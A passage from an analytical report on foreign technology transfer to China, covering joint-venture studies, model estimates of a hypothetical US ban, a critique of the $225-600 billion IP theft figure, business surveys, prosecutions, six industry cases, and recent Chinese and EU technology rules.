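Choi and colleagues used data from 1998 to 2013 and left out ventures with investors from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. They started with 176 Chinese companies that formed their first joint venture in those years. They matched each with up to four companies in the same industry that were similar in size, exports and patents but never had a foreign partner. The two groups' sales moved together for five years before the ventures. Four years afterwards, the partners' sales had grown by 27 percent more. Jiang and colleagues found smaller productivity gains, which is consistent with this result because a firm can also grow by hiring people and buying machines, as these partners did.

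To see whether the Chinese partners had learned from the foreign company, the researchers sorted both sides' patents into 875 technical fields. They computed a score that is 0 when two companies share no fields and 1 when their patents are spread over the fields in the same proportions. The average score was 0.22, and a venture raised it by 0.14 within four years. The researchers kept the foreign company's patents fixed at the year the venture began, so only the Chinese company's later patents could change the score. Like the matching strengths that Bai and colleagues found in cars, this is fairly direct evidence of learning, but it covers only companies that held patents.

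They next looked at whole industries between 1999 and 2012. Suppose that foreign-invested companies in a Chinese industry increased their sales by as much as the entire industry had sold in 1998. The table shows how much faster or slower other firms in that industry would have grown, in percentage points, according to the estimates:

| | Chinese firms | Listed US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +9 | −11 |
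| Employment | +7 | −11 |
| Exports | +20 | −8 |
| Patents | +3 | −1 |

The US export figure includes sales by foreign subsidiaries. The difference in US patents is too small to distinguish from zero, but research spending grew 11 points less in these industries.

American industries that were already struggling may have moved production to China, so their trouble could have caused the investment rather than resulted from it. The researchers tried to rule this out by looking at which industries Korean and Japanese companies expanded into in India. Trouble in an American industry is unlikely to have caused that expansion, but the same kinds of industry attracted foreign investors in China. When they used only the part of China's foreign investment that followed this pattern, the estimated loss in US sales grew from 11 to 17 points. Labour-intensive industries could still distort the estimate,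 because they were leaving rich countries for many reasons, but adjusting for labour intensity and similar traits made little difference.

A bigger problem is that the industry figures include wholly foreign-owned companies as well as joint ventures, and investors from every country. An American manufacturer could lose sales to a Japanese-owned factory in China even if that factory passed no technology to local firms. The figures are good evidence that foreign investment in China was associated with losses for US firms, but they do not measure how much of the loss came from technology transfer.

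### How a profitable venture can cost a country money

Choi and colleagues argue that US companies' choice to form these ventures does not show that the ventures were good for the United States, because each company considers only its own gains and losses.

In a hypothetical example, an American company, Alpha, can earn $30 million from a joint venture, but its Chinese partner will learn from the venture and later take $10 million of Alpha's other profits. Alpha still gains $20 million, so it accepts. But the Chinese company also uses what it learned to take $8 million from each of Alpha's four American rivals, or $32 million in total, so American companies as a group lose $12 million. If Alpha had to compensate its rivals, it would refuse the venture, because it would pay $32 million to earn $20 million.

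The result changes if somebody else would take Alpha's place:

| In millions of dollars | Alpha | Its four US rivals | US companies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha accepts | +20 | −32 | −12 |
| Alpha refuses and nobody replaces it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha refuses and a Japanese company replaces it | −10 | −32 | −42 |

If a Japanese company would teach the Chinese partner the same things, Alpha's refusal makes the United States worse off. The train makers faced this situation in 2004, when China's railway ministry could choose among four foreign suppliers.

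Besides affecting profits, joint ventures can lower prices for American buyers by increasing competition from China, and they affect American wages by moving production there. To add up these effects, Choi and colleagues built a model of the US and Chinese economies. In each industry, one leading US firm can form a venture with the leading Chinese firm, while smaller US firms cannot. The venture uses cheaper Chinese labour and avoids the cost of shipping goods to China. It also makes the Chinese partner much more likely to catch up, and other Chinese firms then learn from the partner. The researchers chose the model's parameters so that simulated firms would reproduce the sales patterns found in the real data.

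### A hypothetical ban

They then used the model to estimate what would have happened if the US government had banned new joint ventures in China from 1999. They measured welfare by what households can consume, leaving out national security. A 1 percent welfare gain is equivalent to a permanent 1 percent increase in consumption.

| Policy in the model | US welfare | Chinese welfare |
|---|---|---|
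| Ban from 1999 | +1.2% | −10.3% |
| Ban from 1999 only where the US leader was at least about twice as productive | +1.3% | −10.3% |
| Ventures allowed, but without direct learning by the partner | +3.2% | −5.3% |
| Ban from 2025 | −0.7% | −2.5% |

Under the 1999 ban, the profits of leading US firms fall by 22 percent, while their smaller competitors earn 4.9 percent more and real wages rise by 2.9 percent. For every $1,000 of US income, leading firms lose about $10, their competitors gain $3, and workers gain $26. Total US profits therefore fall, but the country gains overall because wages rise. Wages rise because leading firms produce more at home and because US firms innovate more when their inventions leak more slowly. The harm to rivals in the Alpha example does occur in the model, but it is smaller in total than the harm to workers.

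The rivals' losses still matter for which ventures go ahead. When the researchers modeled a rule requiring leading firms to compensate their competitors, far fewer ventures formed and US welfare rose by 1.7 percent, more than under a complete ban. Banning the ventures that remained would have lowered US welfare by 0.6 percent. A government would struggle to run such a scheme because it would have to estimate each competitor's losses in advance, and the researchers admit that it may be difficult to enforce.

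Under the 1999 ban, US consumption is lower at first and takes about twenty years to overtake the level it would have reached with joint ventures. China loses so much more than the US gains that the ban reduces the two countries' combined welfare unless American welfare gets at least 89 percent of the weight.

### Why the date changes the answer

By 2025 most of the knowledge had already moved. Value added per worker in Chinese manufacturing rose from 8 percent of the US level in 1999 to 38 percent in 2020. A ban on joint ventures would therefore protect less, but would still cost US companies their profits from the ventures. Choi and Shin (2025), in *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?*, conclude that the case for a ban depends on the size of the technology gap. Their result for 2025 is an average for manufacturing, so it might differ for an industry in which US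 companies still lead by a wide margin.

This dependence on the gap follows largely from how the model represents learning. Leading US firms start out almost ten times as productive as Chinese ones. A Chinese firm in the model reaches its partner's level in a single jump, which happens after six or seven years on average with a venture and about forty without one. The wider the gap, the bigger the jump, so a ban is bound to look more useful in 1999 than in 2025. Jiang and colleagues measured improvements far smaller than tenfold. Their revenue figures could miss gains that firms passed on as lower prices, but the slow progress of the state carmakers also suggests more gradual learning.

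Some other assumptions matter especially for the benefit of the 1999 ban:

- Joint ventures are the only kind of foreign investment in the model, so a US company that cannot form one has to produce at home. In reality many companies would have opened their own factories in China. Wholly foreign-owned companies already accounted for 36 percent of foreign investment there in 1997 and 77 percent in 2012. American workers would then have gained much less.
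- The United States is China's only source of foreign technology. Adding Japan could make a US ban useless, as in the Alpha example. The researchers reply that it could also make a ban more effective, because Japanese companies might be in less of a hurry to share technology if no American competitor could do so first.
- The extra innovation matters a great deal. Without it, the US gain shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4 percent.
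- The Chinese government does not respond, although it would probably have spent more on research if the United States had banned joint ventures.

The US gain from the 1999 ban stayed between about 0.8 and 1.7 percent when the researchers varied the speed of learning, the initial gap and the division of profits, so the result is fairly robust within the model. The most important omission is probably the possibility that American companies could build their own factories in China.

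### Did the policy help China?

A ban on joint ventures differs from China dropping its demand for technology, because without the demand foreign companies could still invest, and more of them might. Economists disagree about whether China would have gained from dropping the demand.

*Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) found that the technology-for-market-access policy brought China large welfare gains at the expense of the countries that invested there. The paper's model treats know-how as capital that a company can use in many places at once, so a company can run a better process in both Ohio and Shanghai without paying for the research twice. If China demands a share of that know-how in return for access, it gets technology that it would have had to spend heavily to develop. The foreign company may still accept because the Chinese market is so large. *The Costs of Quid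 Pro Quo*, by the same economists, argues that China therefore had a very strong incentive to keep the policy.

Ma and Zhang (2024), in *How do Multinationals Impact China’s Technology?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about China's economy. They collected 2.3 million patents that companies applied for in China between 2000 and 2015. Foreign parent companies had filed 18 percent of the applications and their affiliates in China another 6 percent. Chinese companies bought or licensed 4.2 percent of these foreign-owned patents. The two economists used such figures to set up a model of manufacturing in 62 countries, and then removed foreign companies or the policy from it:

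| Change in the model | Ideas owned by China | China's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign production or spillovers in China | −27.3% | −13.7% |
| Foreign companies stay, but China drops the policy | −37.3% | +10.4% |

So without the policy, China would have owned far less technology but produced more, presumably because foreign companies would have brought more production if they had not had to share their ideas. If foreign companies had stayed away, Chinese firms would have faced less competition and produced about 6 percent more ideas of their own, even though they would have had less to learn from. In the published version of the study, Ma and Zhang (2025) give a slightly larger figure, a 30 percent drop in Chinese-owned ideas if there had been no foreign production or spillovers.

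Choi and colleagues agree with Holmes and colleagues on this point. In Choi and colleagues' model, if joint ventures continued but the Chinese partners learned nothing directly from them, China's welfare would fall by 5.3 percent and US welfare would rise by 3.2 percent.

The economists disagree partly because they measured different things. GDP includes everything that companies produce in China, even when the profits go to owners abroad, while welfare depends on what Chinese households can consume. Dropping the policy could therefore raise GDP by 10 percent and Chinese welfare by much less.

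The models also differ in how they estimate technology transfer. Holmes and colleagues leave out trade and infer the strength of transfer from the amount of foreign investment. Ma and Zhang include trade and measure transfer by patents, which is more direct but misses know-how. If most of what was transferred was know-how, as Apple's suppliers and the carmakers suggest, Ma and Zhang may understate what China gained from requiring foreign companies to work with local partners.

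It is harder to say whether forcing foreign companies into joint ventures added to that gain. Neither study shows whether a compulsory partner learned more than the neighbours of a foreign-owned factory, because Jiang and colleagues looked only at joint ventures, and the industry figures of Choi and colleagues combine joint ventures with wholly foreign-owned companies. Spillovers grew after 2001, when China had dropped many of its joint venture requirements, which suggests that Chinese firms could learn a great deal without being forced on foreign companies as partners.

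## How much intellectual property was lost

Economists who study joint ventures measure changes in productivity and welfare. Public debate relies more on one claim, that intellectual property theft costs the United States $225 billion to $600 billion a year. That figure covers theft by every country, though politicians often blame China for all of it, and most of the estimate is based on a rule of thumb.

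### Rebuilding the estimate

The figure comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by a former director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, and a former ambassador to China, Jon Huntsman. The IP Commission (2017) added up three kinds of loss:

| Billion dollars a year | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit goods | 29 | 41 | Customs data, and an assumption that a fifth of fakes replace a genuine sale |
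| Pirated software | 18 | 18 | 0.1 percent of US GDP |
| Trade secrets | 180 | 540 | 1 to 3 percent of US GDP |
| Total | 227 | 599 | |

The best data are on counterfeits. The OECD and the EU's intellectual property office had estimated from customs seizures that fakes made up as much as 2.5 percent of world trade and about 5 percent of EU imports. The Commission applied both percentages to American imports and got $58 billion to $118 billion. It then added $85 billion for fake American goods sold around the world, for a total of $143 billion to $203 billion. It assumed that 20 percent of these fakes had displaced a genuine sale, but admitted that the true proportion is unknowable. The $85 billion also includes some fakes sold in the United States, so the total counts those twice.

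For software, the Commission cited an industry group's estimate that people were using $52 billion of pirated programs worldwide in 2015. It set the American loss at 0.1 percent of GDP, in line with the group's earlier estimates. Many users of pirated programs would never have paid for them, so the real loss could be much smaller.

Trade secrets make up 79 percent of the Commission's low total and 90 percent of its high one, and this part of the estimate is based on proxies rather than a count of thefts. A 2014 study by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and the non-profit CREATe.org looked at measures such as national research spending and the size of other illicit activities, including corruption and drug trafficking, and concluded that trade secret theft might be worth 1 to 3 percent of GDP. The Commission applied that range to an $18 trillion economy. Using 3 percent instead of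 1 accounts for $360 billion of the $372 billion difference between its low and high totals.

Even the low figure for trade secrets would require about 330 thefts a year as costly as the one at AMSC, where a judge put the loss at more than $550 million. That many thefts could conceivably go unreported, because companies often don't notice them or prefer to keep quiet. The Commission also cited a US intelligence official's estimate that hacking alone cost $400 billion a year. That estimate falls within the Commission's range, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence for it.

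The total could also be too low in one respect. It leaves out most patent infringement, for which the Commission found no reliable data.

### The part that concerns China

The Commission called China the world's main infringer. Its firmest evidence was that 87 percent of the counterfeits seized at the American border came from mainland China or Hong Kong, with 52 percent from the mainland alone. If the share was the same among the counterfeits that customs missed, and a fifth of them displaced a genuine sale, these imports cost about $10 billion to $21 billion a year. The figure is rough because customs seized only 1 or 2 percent of the estimated total.

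Very little of that loss involved technology. Of the counterfeits that customs officials seized worldwide, 95 percent infringed trademarks and only 2 percent infringed patents. Trademark counterfeits, such as fake handbags, take sales from the brand but don't give the factory technical knowledge, such as how to make processors.

The 87 percent was soon applied to the whole $600 billion. In 2017 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, wrote that theft cost American businesses up to $600 billion a year and named China as the main culprit because of its share of seized counterfeits, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *American Genius is under Attack from China* (2017). The IP Commission (2018) itself then compared the $600 billion with America's $375 billion deficit in goods trade with China, a comparison that makes sense only if China caused most of the loss.

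The US International Trade Commission surveyed American companies and estimated that intellectual property infringement in China cost them $48.2 billion in sales, royalties and licence fees in 2009, with a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. Copyright accounted for $23.7 billion, trademarks for $6.1 billion, patents for $1.3 billion and trade secrets for $1.1 billion. The companies could not assign the other $16 billion to a category.

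The agency's figure for trade secrets is probably too low, because companies could report only thefts they knew about and the survey did not cover hacking victims that had no business in China. But the figure is less than a hundredth of the IP Commission's lowest figure for trade secrets. Six years of growth and the inclusion of other countries are unlikely to explain such a gap, so most of it must come from the difference in method.

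### What companies say about requests for technology

The US-China Business Council, which represents around 270 American companies, has asked its members whether anyone required them to transfer technology in the past three years in return for market access. The shares answering yes come from the US-China Business Council's *2024 Member Survey* (2024) and the US-China Business Council's *2025 Member Survey* (2025):

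| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 21% | 19% | 13% | 5% | 13% | 5% | 14% | 9% | 4% | 12% |

The average share fell from 21 percent in the first three surveys to 9 percent in the next seven. The yearly swings are less informative. Each survey covers three years, two of which the previous survey also covered, so the true share should change slowly. A fall from 13 percent to 5 and a return to 13 a year later probably reflect which companies happened to answer. The 2025 survey drew on 130 companies (Fortune, 2025), so 12 percent would be about 16 of them.

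The rise in 2025 may also come from a change of wording, because the Council began asking about disclosing technology as well as transferring it. An official's demand for a chemical formula before approving a product would now count. *Member Survey 2026* (Sullivan, 2026), the latest edition, gives no share for technology requests, but it reports that trade secrets have overtaken patents as members' greatest worry about infringement and that 31 percent of members limit their research in China because of weak enforcement.

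Requests to transfer technology come mostly from other companies. In the US-China Business Council's *2017 Member Survey* (2017), 67 percent of the members that had received such a request said it came from a company during negotiations, 33 percent said the central government and 25 percent said a local government, with more than one answer allowed. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only twelve companies, so they are a rough guide at best. The Council believed that officials were often behind the companies' requests, though it acknowledged that some were a normal part of bargaining.

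In the US-China Business Council's *2019 Member Survey*, some members kept control of their technology or obtained an acceptable fee, and others handed over only part of what the Chinese side wanted. A few withdrew from the deal or accepted terms they considered unacceptable. The problem was therefore serious for the companies it affected, although members ranked it 24th of 27 challenges.

For its *2026 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2026), the American Chamber of Commerce in China asked its members why they share technology. Of those who answered, 67 percent called it a voluntary decision in their own interest and 23 percent said they did it to improve their market access. The remaining tenth cited joint venture rules, informal pressure from officials or other reasons. Among technology and research companies, 33 percent cited market access. An executive who shares a design to win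 a licence could reasonably choose either of the two main answers, so the survey cannot establish how much of this sharing is forced.

European companies have reported more pressure than American ones. In the European Union Chamber of Commerce's 2018 survey, 19 percent of 532 companies felt compelled to transfer technology for market access. Citeline's *China Forced Tech Transfer Still A Problem, EU Firms Say* gives a share of 20 percent from another edition, with more complaints in chemicals, medicine and cars. A company can feel compelled without receiving a direct request, which may explain the higher European shares. Huld's *European Business in China* lists market access, regulation and the slow economy as the main complaints in the chamber's 2026 survey.

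### Who answers the surveys

Several biases make the problem look smaller than it is. A company that depends on Chinese officials for permits may not want to accuse them, even anonymously. Companies that left China because of such demands no longer belong to these groups, and those that refused the terms and never entered may not have joined. The three-year window also excludes technology that carmakers and train makers gave up long ago. In Sullivan's survey, 81 percent of respondents had been in China for more than twenty years.

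Other biases push the survey figures up. Business groups use their surveys to lobby both governments, and members with a grievance have more reason to respond. The surveys also count a customer's routine request that the company refused without consequence the same as an ultimatum.

The trends are also uncertain because the survey respondents change from year to year. About 40 percent of the companies that answer the European chamber's survey one year do not answer the next, and only 2 percent of respondents answered every year from 2017 to 2025. The long decline in the American figures could be partly because companies with the worst experiences left. But a real decline is plausible, since China also removed many ownership caps in these years and its companies had less left to learn. The US International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* says American companies still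 report pressure to transfer technology and to move research to China.

None of these shares can be converted into a dollar value, because they don't measure what the technology was worth. If 4 percent of companies received a request, those companies might have held outdated designs or the most valuable technology in their industry.

### Prosecutions and the China Initiative

On 1 November 2018 the US Justice Department announced the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft, and the indictment of UMC and Fujian Jinhua. The department said about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 percent of its trade secret cases had some connection to China. These percentages cover only the cases prosecutors chose to bring, so they would rise if investigators looked harder at China, even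 if theft did not increase.

The department never published a complete list of cases, so reporters at MIT Technology Review compiled one. In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), they found 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations from universities and grant agencies. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

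About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Some cases were still open and many defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, so the rest were not necessarily innocent. But the cases against academics went badly for prosecutors. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury had failed to agree. Four months later prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

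The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its head of national security said that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias, although he had found no case motivated by prejudice. Prosecutions for trade secret theft continued.

A broader count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, lists 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to early 2023. About half targeted commercial technology. The list includes accusations that no court has tested. It leaves out more than 1,200 civil lawsuits over intellectual property and any theft that stayed secret.

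These counts show that Chinese theft of American technology happens repeatedly, but they are poor evidence of its total cost. One case can cost more than fifty others combined, and a hacker may copy files that no company ever manages to use.

### Licence payments and Chinese courts

China also buys a great deal of foreign intellectual property. Its recorded payments for using it were $28.6 billion in 2017, with about a quarter going to American owners, and exceeded $40 billion a year in the early 2020s. Menaldo and Wittstock, in *Does Technology Transfer from the US to China harm American firms*, cite record royalties as evidence that most transfer is lawful and voluntary. They call American complaints "hyperbolic" and argue that theft is inefficient because stealing a blueprint does not provide the know-how needed to use it.

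CXMT's slow progress with the recipe it allegedly took from Samsung supports their point about know-how, but Sinovel was running AMSC's stolen software in its turbines within months. Rising royalties also do not show that theft fell, because a company can license one technology and steal another.

The payments are an imperfect measure of technology transfer. They include fees for brands, films and restaurant franchises. They also include what a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary pays its own parent, which may bring no knowledge to a Chinese-owned firm. They exclude technology that foreign companies included in the price of equipment or exchanged for shares in a joint venture, and everything Apple taught its suppliers for free.

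Foreign companies have done better in Chinese courts than AMSC's experience suggests, at least in patent cases. Renjun Bian's *Many Things You Know about Patent Infringement Litigation in China Are Wrong* (2018) examined 1,663 patent infringement judgments from 2014. Patent owners won about 80 percent of the cases, and foreign owners did at least as well as Chinese ones. But foreign companies may bring only their strongest cases, so their success rate does not prove that courts treat them equally.

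Infringement of a published patent is also easier to prove than the copying of secret software, which probably explains much of the difference between Bian's results and AMSC's.

Companies that win an infringement case may still not get an effective remedy. In the US-China Business Council's 2025 survey, 43 percent of members complained that local authorities enforced rulings inconsistently or inadequately, and 42 percent that penalties were too low to deter infringement. Members also told the Council that enforcement was more likely when a case suited China's industrial priorities. In a sign of progress, the share of respondents to AmCham China's survey who named the difficulty of pursuing infringers as their main problem fell from 39 to 29 percent in a year.

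### Why theft and transfer cannot be added together

Counterfeits and piracy linked to China have probably cost American companies tens of billions of dollars a year, although that estimate relies on old surveys and an assumption about lost sales. There is no credible total for stolen trade secrets. Single cases have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the annual loss could easily run into billions. But the evidence does not support $180 billion, let alone $540 billion, as a measurement of what China took.

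Adding a sum for technology transfer to the theft estimates would not give a better total. Theft estimates try to measure the owner's loss, while transfer may be recorded as a payment to the owner or as the recipient's gain. Suppose a foreign company licenses a design to a Chinese partner for $50 million. The partner earns $200 million from the design and later takes $80 million of profit from the foreign company. The transfer could be counted as $50 million, $200 million, $80 million, or the foreign company's net loss of $30 million. If the partner had stolen the design, it might still have earned $200 million, but the owner would have lost $80 million and received no fee.

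Even the $80 million is a loss from the transfer only if the Chinese company could not have obtained a similar design from another supplier. In the case of trains, China could have obtained similar designs elsewhere.

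## What the cases share and how they are interpreted

No single sum covers what foreign companies lost in China, but the six cases can be compared point by point:

| Case | Route, and who chose it | What Chinese firms learned | What the foreign firm gained and lost | Did Chinese firms catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Joint ventures, required by the government; later Tesla's own factory, by agreement | Quality, engineering and supplier standards | Years of profit, then a shrinking market share | Yes, mostly companies without a joint venture |
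| Trains | Paid licences, required by the railway ministry | How to build foreign trains, later how to redesign them | Large orders, then a cheaper competitor | Yes, though high-speed exports came slowly |
| Wind turbines | Theft through an AMSC engineer, chosen by Sinovel | How to run and alter the software of one existing model | A $57.5 million settlement, but the loss of its main customer | Sinovel did not; competitors that licensed designs did |
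| Apple's suppliers | Training, chosen by Apple | Precise manufacturing in huge volumes | Very large profits, then stronger competitors and dependence on China | Yes |
| Processors | A licence, agreed between AMD and its partner | How to adapt and sell a finished design | About $200 million in licence income by 2019, no clear loss | Not in design, on the public evidence |
| Memory chips | Hiring of Samsung engineers, some accused of using a stolen recipe, chosen by CXMT | A complete production process | No gain for Samsung, and more competition | Nearly |

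How a Chinese company acquired foreign technology is a poor predictor of how well it did. Sinovel stole software from AMSC but still declined, while CXMT became the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. BYD had no foreign partner, yet it overtook state carmakers that had worked with foreign partners for decades. Whether a foreign company agreed to the transfer is a better predictor of how that company fared. Most of those that agreed earned well from it for some years, while AMSC and Samsung got little or nothing in return for what they lost.

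### Conditions for catching up

Five conditions could explain why some Chinese firms caught up: capable local engineers, competition among foreign sellers, a large protected market, state finance, and the kind of knowledge involved. The six cases cannot prove which of these mattered, because several conditions were usually present together and the cases are well known partly because of how they ended. The most useful evidence comes from places where one condition was missing.

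Capable engineers made the most consistent difference to whether Chinese companies benefited from foreign technology. When China bought train technology, companies other than the two big train makers gained almost exclusively in cities whose universities had already patented in related fields. Fujian Jinhua had state money and a factory worth more than $5 billion, but it relied on UMC for its manufacturing process and had no alternative when UMC stopped work. Jinhua is weaker evidence than the train purchases because the American export ban also cut off its supply of equipment.

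Competition among foreign sellers made it easier for Chinese buyers to obtain technology. The railway ministry could choose among four train makers and got drawings and training from all of them. Knorr-Bremse, which supplied most of the brakes, transferred no technology. But a lack of competitors did not always protect a seller. Sinovel depended on AMSC's software and stole it. The lithography project in Shenzhen reportedly hired people who had worked for ASML, the only maker of EUV machines.

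Protection from foreign competition was neither necessary nor sufficient for firms in China to advance. State carmakers had it for decades but made hardly any cars of their own before 2006. Apple's suppliers grew without it, even though Apple made them bid against one another. Like the train makers, they had very large orders, which gave their factories years of practice.

State finance probably mattered most in memory chips, where a company has to build a factory costing billions before it sells anything. CXMT could survive years of delay, which few private newcomers could have done. Luxshare needed less state help, because orders from Foxconn and then Apple paid for much of its learning.

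The kind of knowledge affected how quickly a Chinese firm could use it and how long it stayed useful. Sinovel was running the stolen software within months but did not learn from the code how to build a larger turbine. Hygon sold products based on its licensed design for years. CXMT needed years to mass-produce chips with the recipe it allegedly took from Samsung. Once a factory has mastered a process, it can use much of the same skill for other customers, as Apple's suppliers did. Research can also close a gap in design knowledge. The foreign train makers withheld their design principles, and China paid for the research to develop faster trains without them.

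Every clear success had good engineers and large orders, but these did not guarantee success. Hygon also had eager state customers, and it has yet to show that it can design a better processor core.

### The case for coercion and theft

The US Trade Representative and many members of Congress hold that the Chinese state took the technology unfairly, by using its control over entry to a huge market to get terms that companies would have refused in a free negotiation. In their view, a signed contract is weak evidence that a company agreed freely, because refusing would have handed the market to a competitor. AMSC kept its secrets out of the contract, but its customer stole them, and after more than five years Chinese courts had given it no remedy.

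Menaldo and Wittstock reject this reading, but they list other methods that its supporters describe, including security reviews and product tests that expose secrets, antitrust investigations with little basis, and regulatory panels that pass what they learn to Chinese competitors. None of these depends on a joint venture rule, so they could continue after China lifted its ownership caps. Critics also argue that Chinese companies save money by using foreign inventions and then undercut the firms that paid for the research. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said China seemed "determined to steal its way up the economic ladder".

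The AMSC and train maker cases support this reading well, although only AMSC had its technology stolen. The reading fits Apple and AMD poorly, because both shared technology mainly for their own commercial reasons. Surveys also suggest that a minority of companies face explicit demands to transfer technology.

### The case for a bargain

Menaldo and Wittstock, the Chinese government and the economist Nicholas Lardy, who found no breach of WTO rules, all defend some version of the opposite view, that foreign companies knew the terms of entry and decided they were worth accepting. Many of these companies went on to make further deals. Siemens lost the 2004 tender and returned a year later on worse terms, and Bombardier kept winning Chinese orders with its local partner. Repeated deals are better evidence than a single deal that a company benefited, because by then it knew what it had given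 up in the first one.

Menaldo and Wittstock add that China's methods were typical of countries catching up with richer ones, citing the industrialisation of Europe and of the "Asian Tigers" (usually South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore). They also note that leading countries have worried about rising ones before, as Britain did about the Netherlands in the seventeenth century and the United States did about Japan in the 1980s. They see the complaints as really being about how to divide a large surplus that would not exist without the trade. Theft happens, but they regard it as occasional and found in most countries.

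This argument is convincing about the companies that signed but much weaker about everyone else, because a company cannot consent on behalf of its competitors or workers. Menaldo and Wittstock conclude that American workers and consumers were not harmed, but in the model by Choi and colleagues, an early ban on joint ventures would have raised American wages. Earlier countries did the same as China, which makes its policy normal but does not show that it was harmless. Menaldo and Wittstock also leave national security aside as a separate question.

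### The case for Chinese effort and industrial policy

Many countries hosted foreign factories, but few produced companies like BYD or CRRC. Supporters of the third reading explain the difference by China's engineers, fierce domestic competition and government spending. Foreign technology was one input, and often not the most expensive. For trains, China paid far less in transfer fees than it then spent developing faster models. Across all industries, spillovers from joint ventures explained only about 5 percent of average productivity growth between 1998 and 2007.

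The scale of Chinese spending supports this. According to Menaldo and Wittstock, China accounted for 24 percent of the world's research and development in 2017 and planned to spend more than $200 billion on its 5G mobile network, with large contracts for Huawei. Such purchases let a company grow large at home before it competes abroad.

It is hard to divide the credit between foreign knowledge and Chinese effort. If a factory needs both foreign production know-how and skilled engineers, removing either one stops production, so the whole result could be credited to either. The 5 percent figure also covers only spillovers from joint ventures, not licences, contract manufacturing or theft. And some of the Chinese effort went into acquiring foreign knowledge, as when the government offered signing bonuses to chip experts abroad.

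### What evidence would separate the readings

The three interpretations partly address different questions, so one can believe that the terms were unfair, that most companies profited from them anyway, and that China's technological progress came mostly from its own investment. They conflict in their claims about what would have happened otherwise.

One way to tell coercion from a bargain is to look at what companies did once they were free to choose. As China relaxed its ownership rules, foreign investors moved from joint ventures to companies of their own, which suggests that many had accepted a partner only because they had to. Yet spillovers to Chinese firms grew in the same years. Companies' internal estimates from before signing would be better evidence, because they would show the price at which each company would have sold its technology without the condition.

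Dated engineering records are needed to determine whether a Chinese company copied a technology or developed it. In the CXMT case, for example, a log of failed trials would support the defendants who say they rebuilt Samsung's process from experience, while a recipe that worked almost at once would support the prosecutors.

Separating the effects of foreign technology and Chinese effort requires a case in which one changed and the other did not. American export controls on chips come closest, because they cut off much of the foreign technology while Chinese state support continued. Fields in which Chinese companies lead the world also provide a little evidence, because a company cannot overtake the leader by copying alone, though copying may have brought it close enough to do so.

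### China's limits on technology leaving the country

China now guards some of its own technology. Its first administrative regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026 (China Daily, *Optimized outflow rules take effect*, 2026). Lawyers at Freshfields say it introduces a broad national security review and penalties that can include personal liability (Law360, *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*). Observers also expect it to restrict leaks of research and authorise retaliation against trade barriers (Jennings, *Beijing asserts control over China’s offshore tech transfers with landmark law*, 2026).

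More detailed rules from the economic planning agency followed on 1 December. They require Chinese investors to report serious problems abroad, including foreign demands to hand over technology. The agency said a few countries had made such demands, and it called their measures discriminatory (China Economic Review's *China tightens rules on outbound capital* (2026)).

In October the government also proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of export bans and restrictions, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The draft would ban 14 and restrict 26. AI accounts for 23, solar power for 12 and biomedicine for 5. The bans would cover perovskite solar cells, a newer type that could be more efficient, and the core technology of AI models trained on sensitive national data. The restrictions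 would cover designs for AI chips that stack or closely combine several pieces of silicon. Anything already public through open source or academic papers would stay exempt.

The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, told Global Times that certain countries were imposing "direct or indirect forced technology transfer" on China. An unnamed solar executive described the policy as opening up mature technologies while protecting advanced ones. Foreign carmakers in China followed much the same policy in the 1980s.

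China may restrict more technology exports. In June, Chinese scientists listed technologies in 63 sectors that might benefit from export restrictions (The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026)). The list is a proposal and does not bind the government.

These measures fit poorly with Beijing's claim that transfers to China were ordinary business, because they allow the state to keep technology from a willing buyer. They do not show that the earlier transfers were unfair. The United States and other governments also restrict technology exports.

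### Europe asks for technology, and the United States shuts it out

In March 2026 the European Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act with conditions similar to China's old ones for foreign investments above 100 million euros in batteries, electric cars, solar power and critical raw materials. The possible conditions include joint ventures with European partners, technology transfer and a 49 percent cap on foreign ownership, according to Dechert's *The Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026); China's cap for carmakers was 50 percent.

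The EU's proposed investment rules would cover only investors from countries with more than 40 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity in the industry. The wording is neutral, but Reed Smith's *EU's Industrial Accelerator Act proposes tighter control of foreign investments* says it "squarely aims" at Chinese companies. Houthoff's *Proposed Industrial Accelerator Act* explains that an investor would have to meet at least four of six conditions. An investor might therefore avoid the ownership cap by meeting four of the others. The proposal leaves out AI and semiconductors.

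The European Parliament's lead negotiators want stricter terms in the Industrial Accelerator Act than the Commission proposed (Euronews, *European Parliament's report tightens investment conditions in the EU*, 2026). A chamber representing more than 1,000 Chinese-invested companies in the EU has objected to the investment conditions, among other parts of the act (Global Times, *EU's Industrial Accelerator Act risks 'counterproductive effects'*, 2026). Ministers were still debating the act on 3 December (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)*, 2026).

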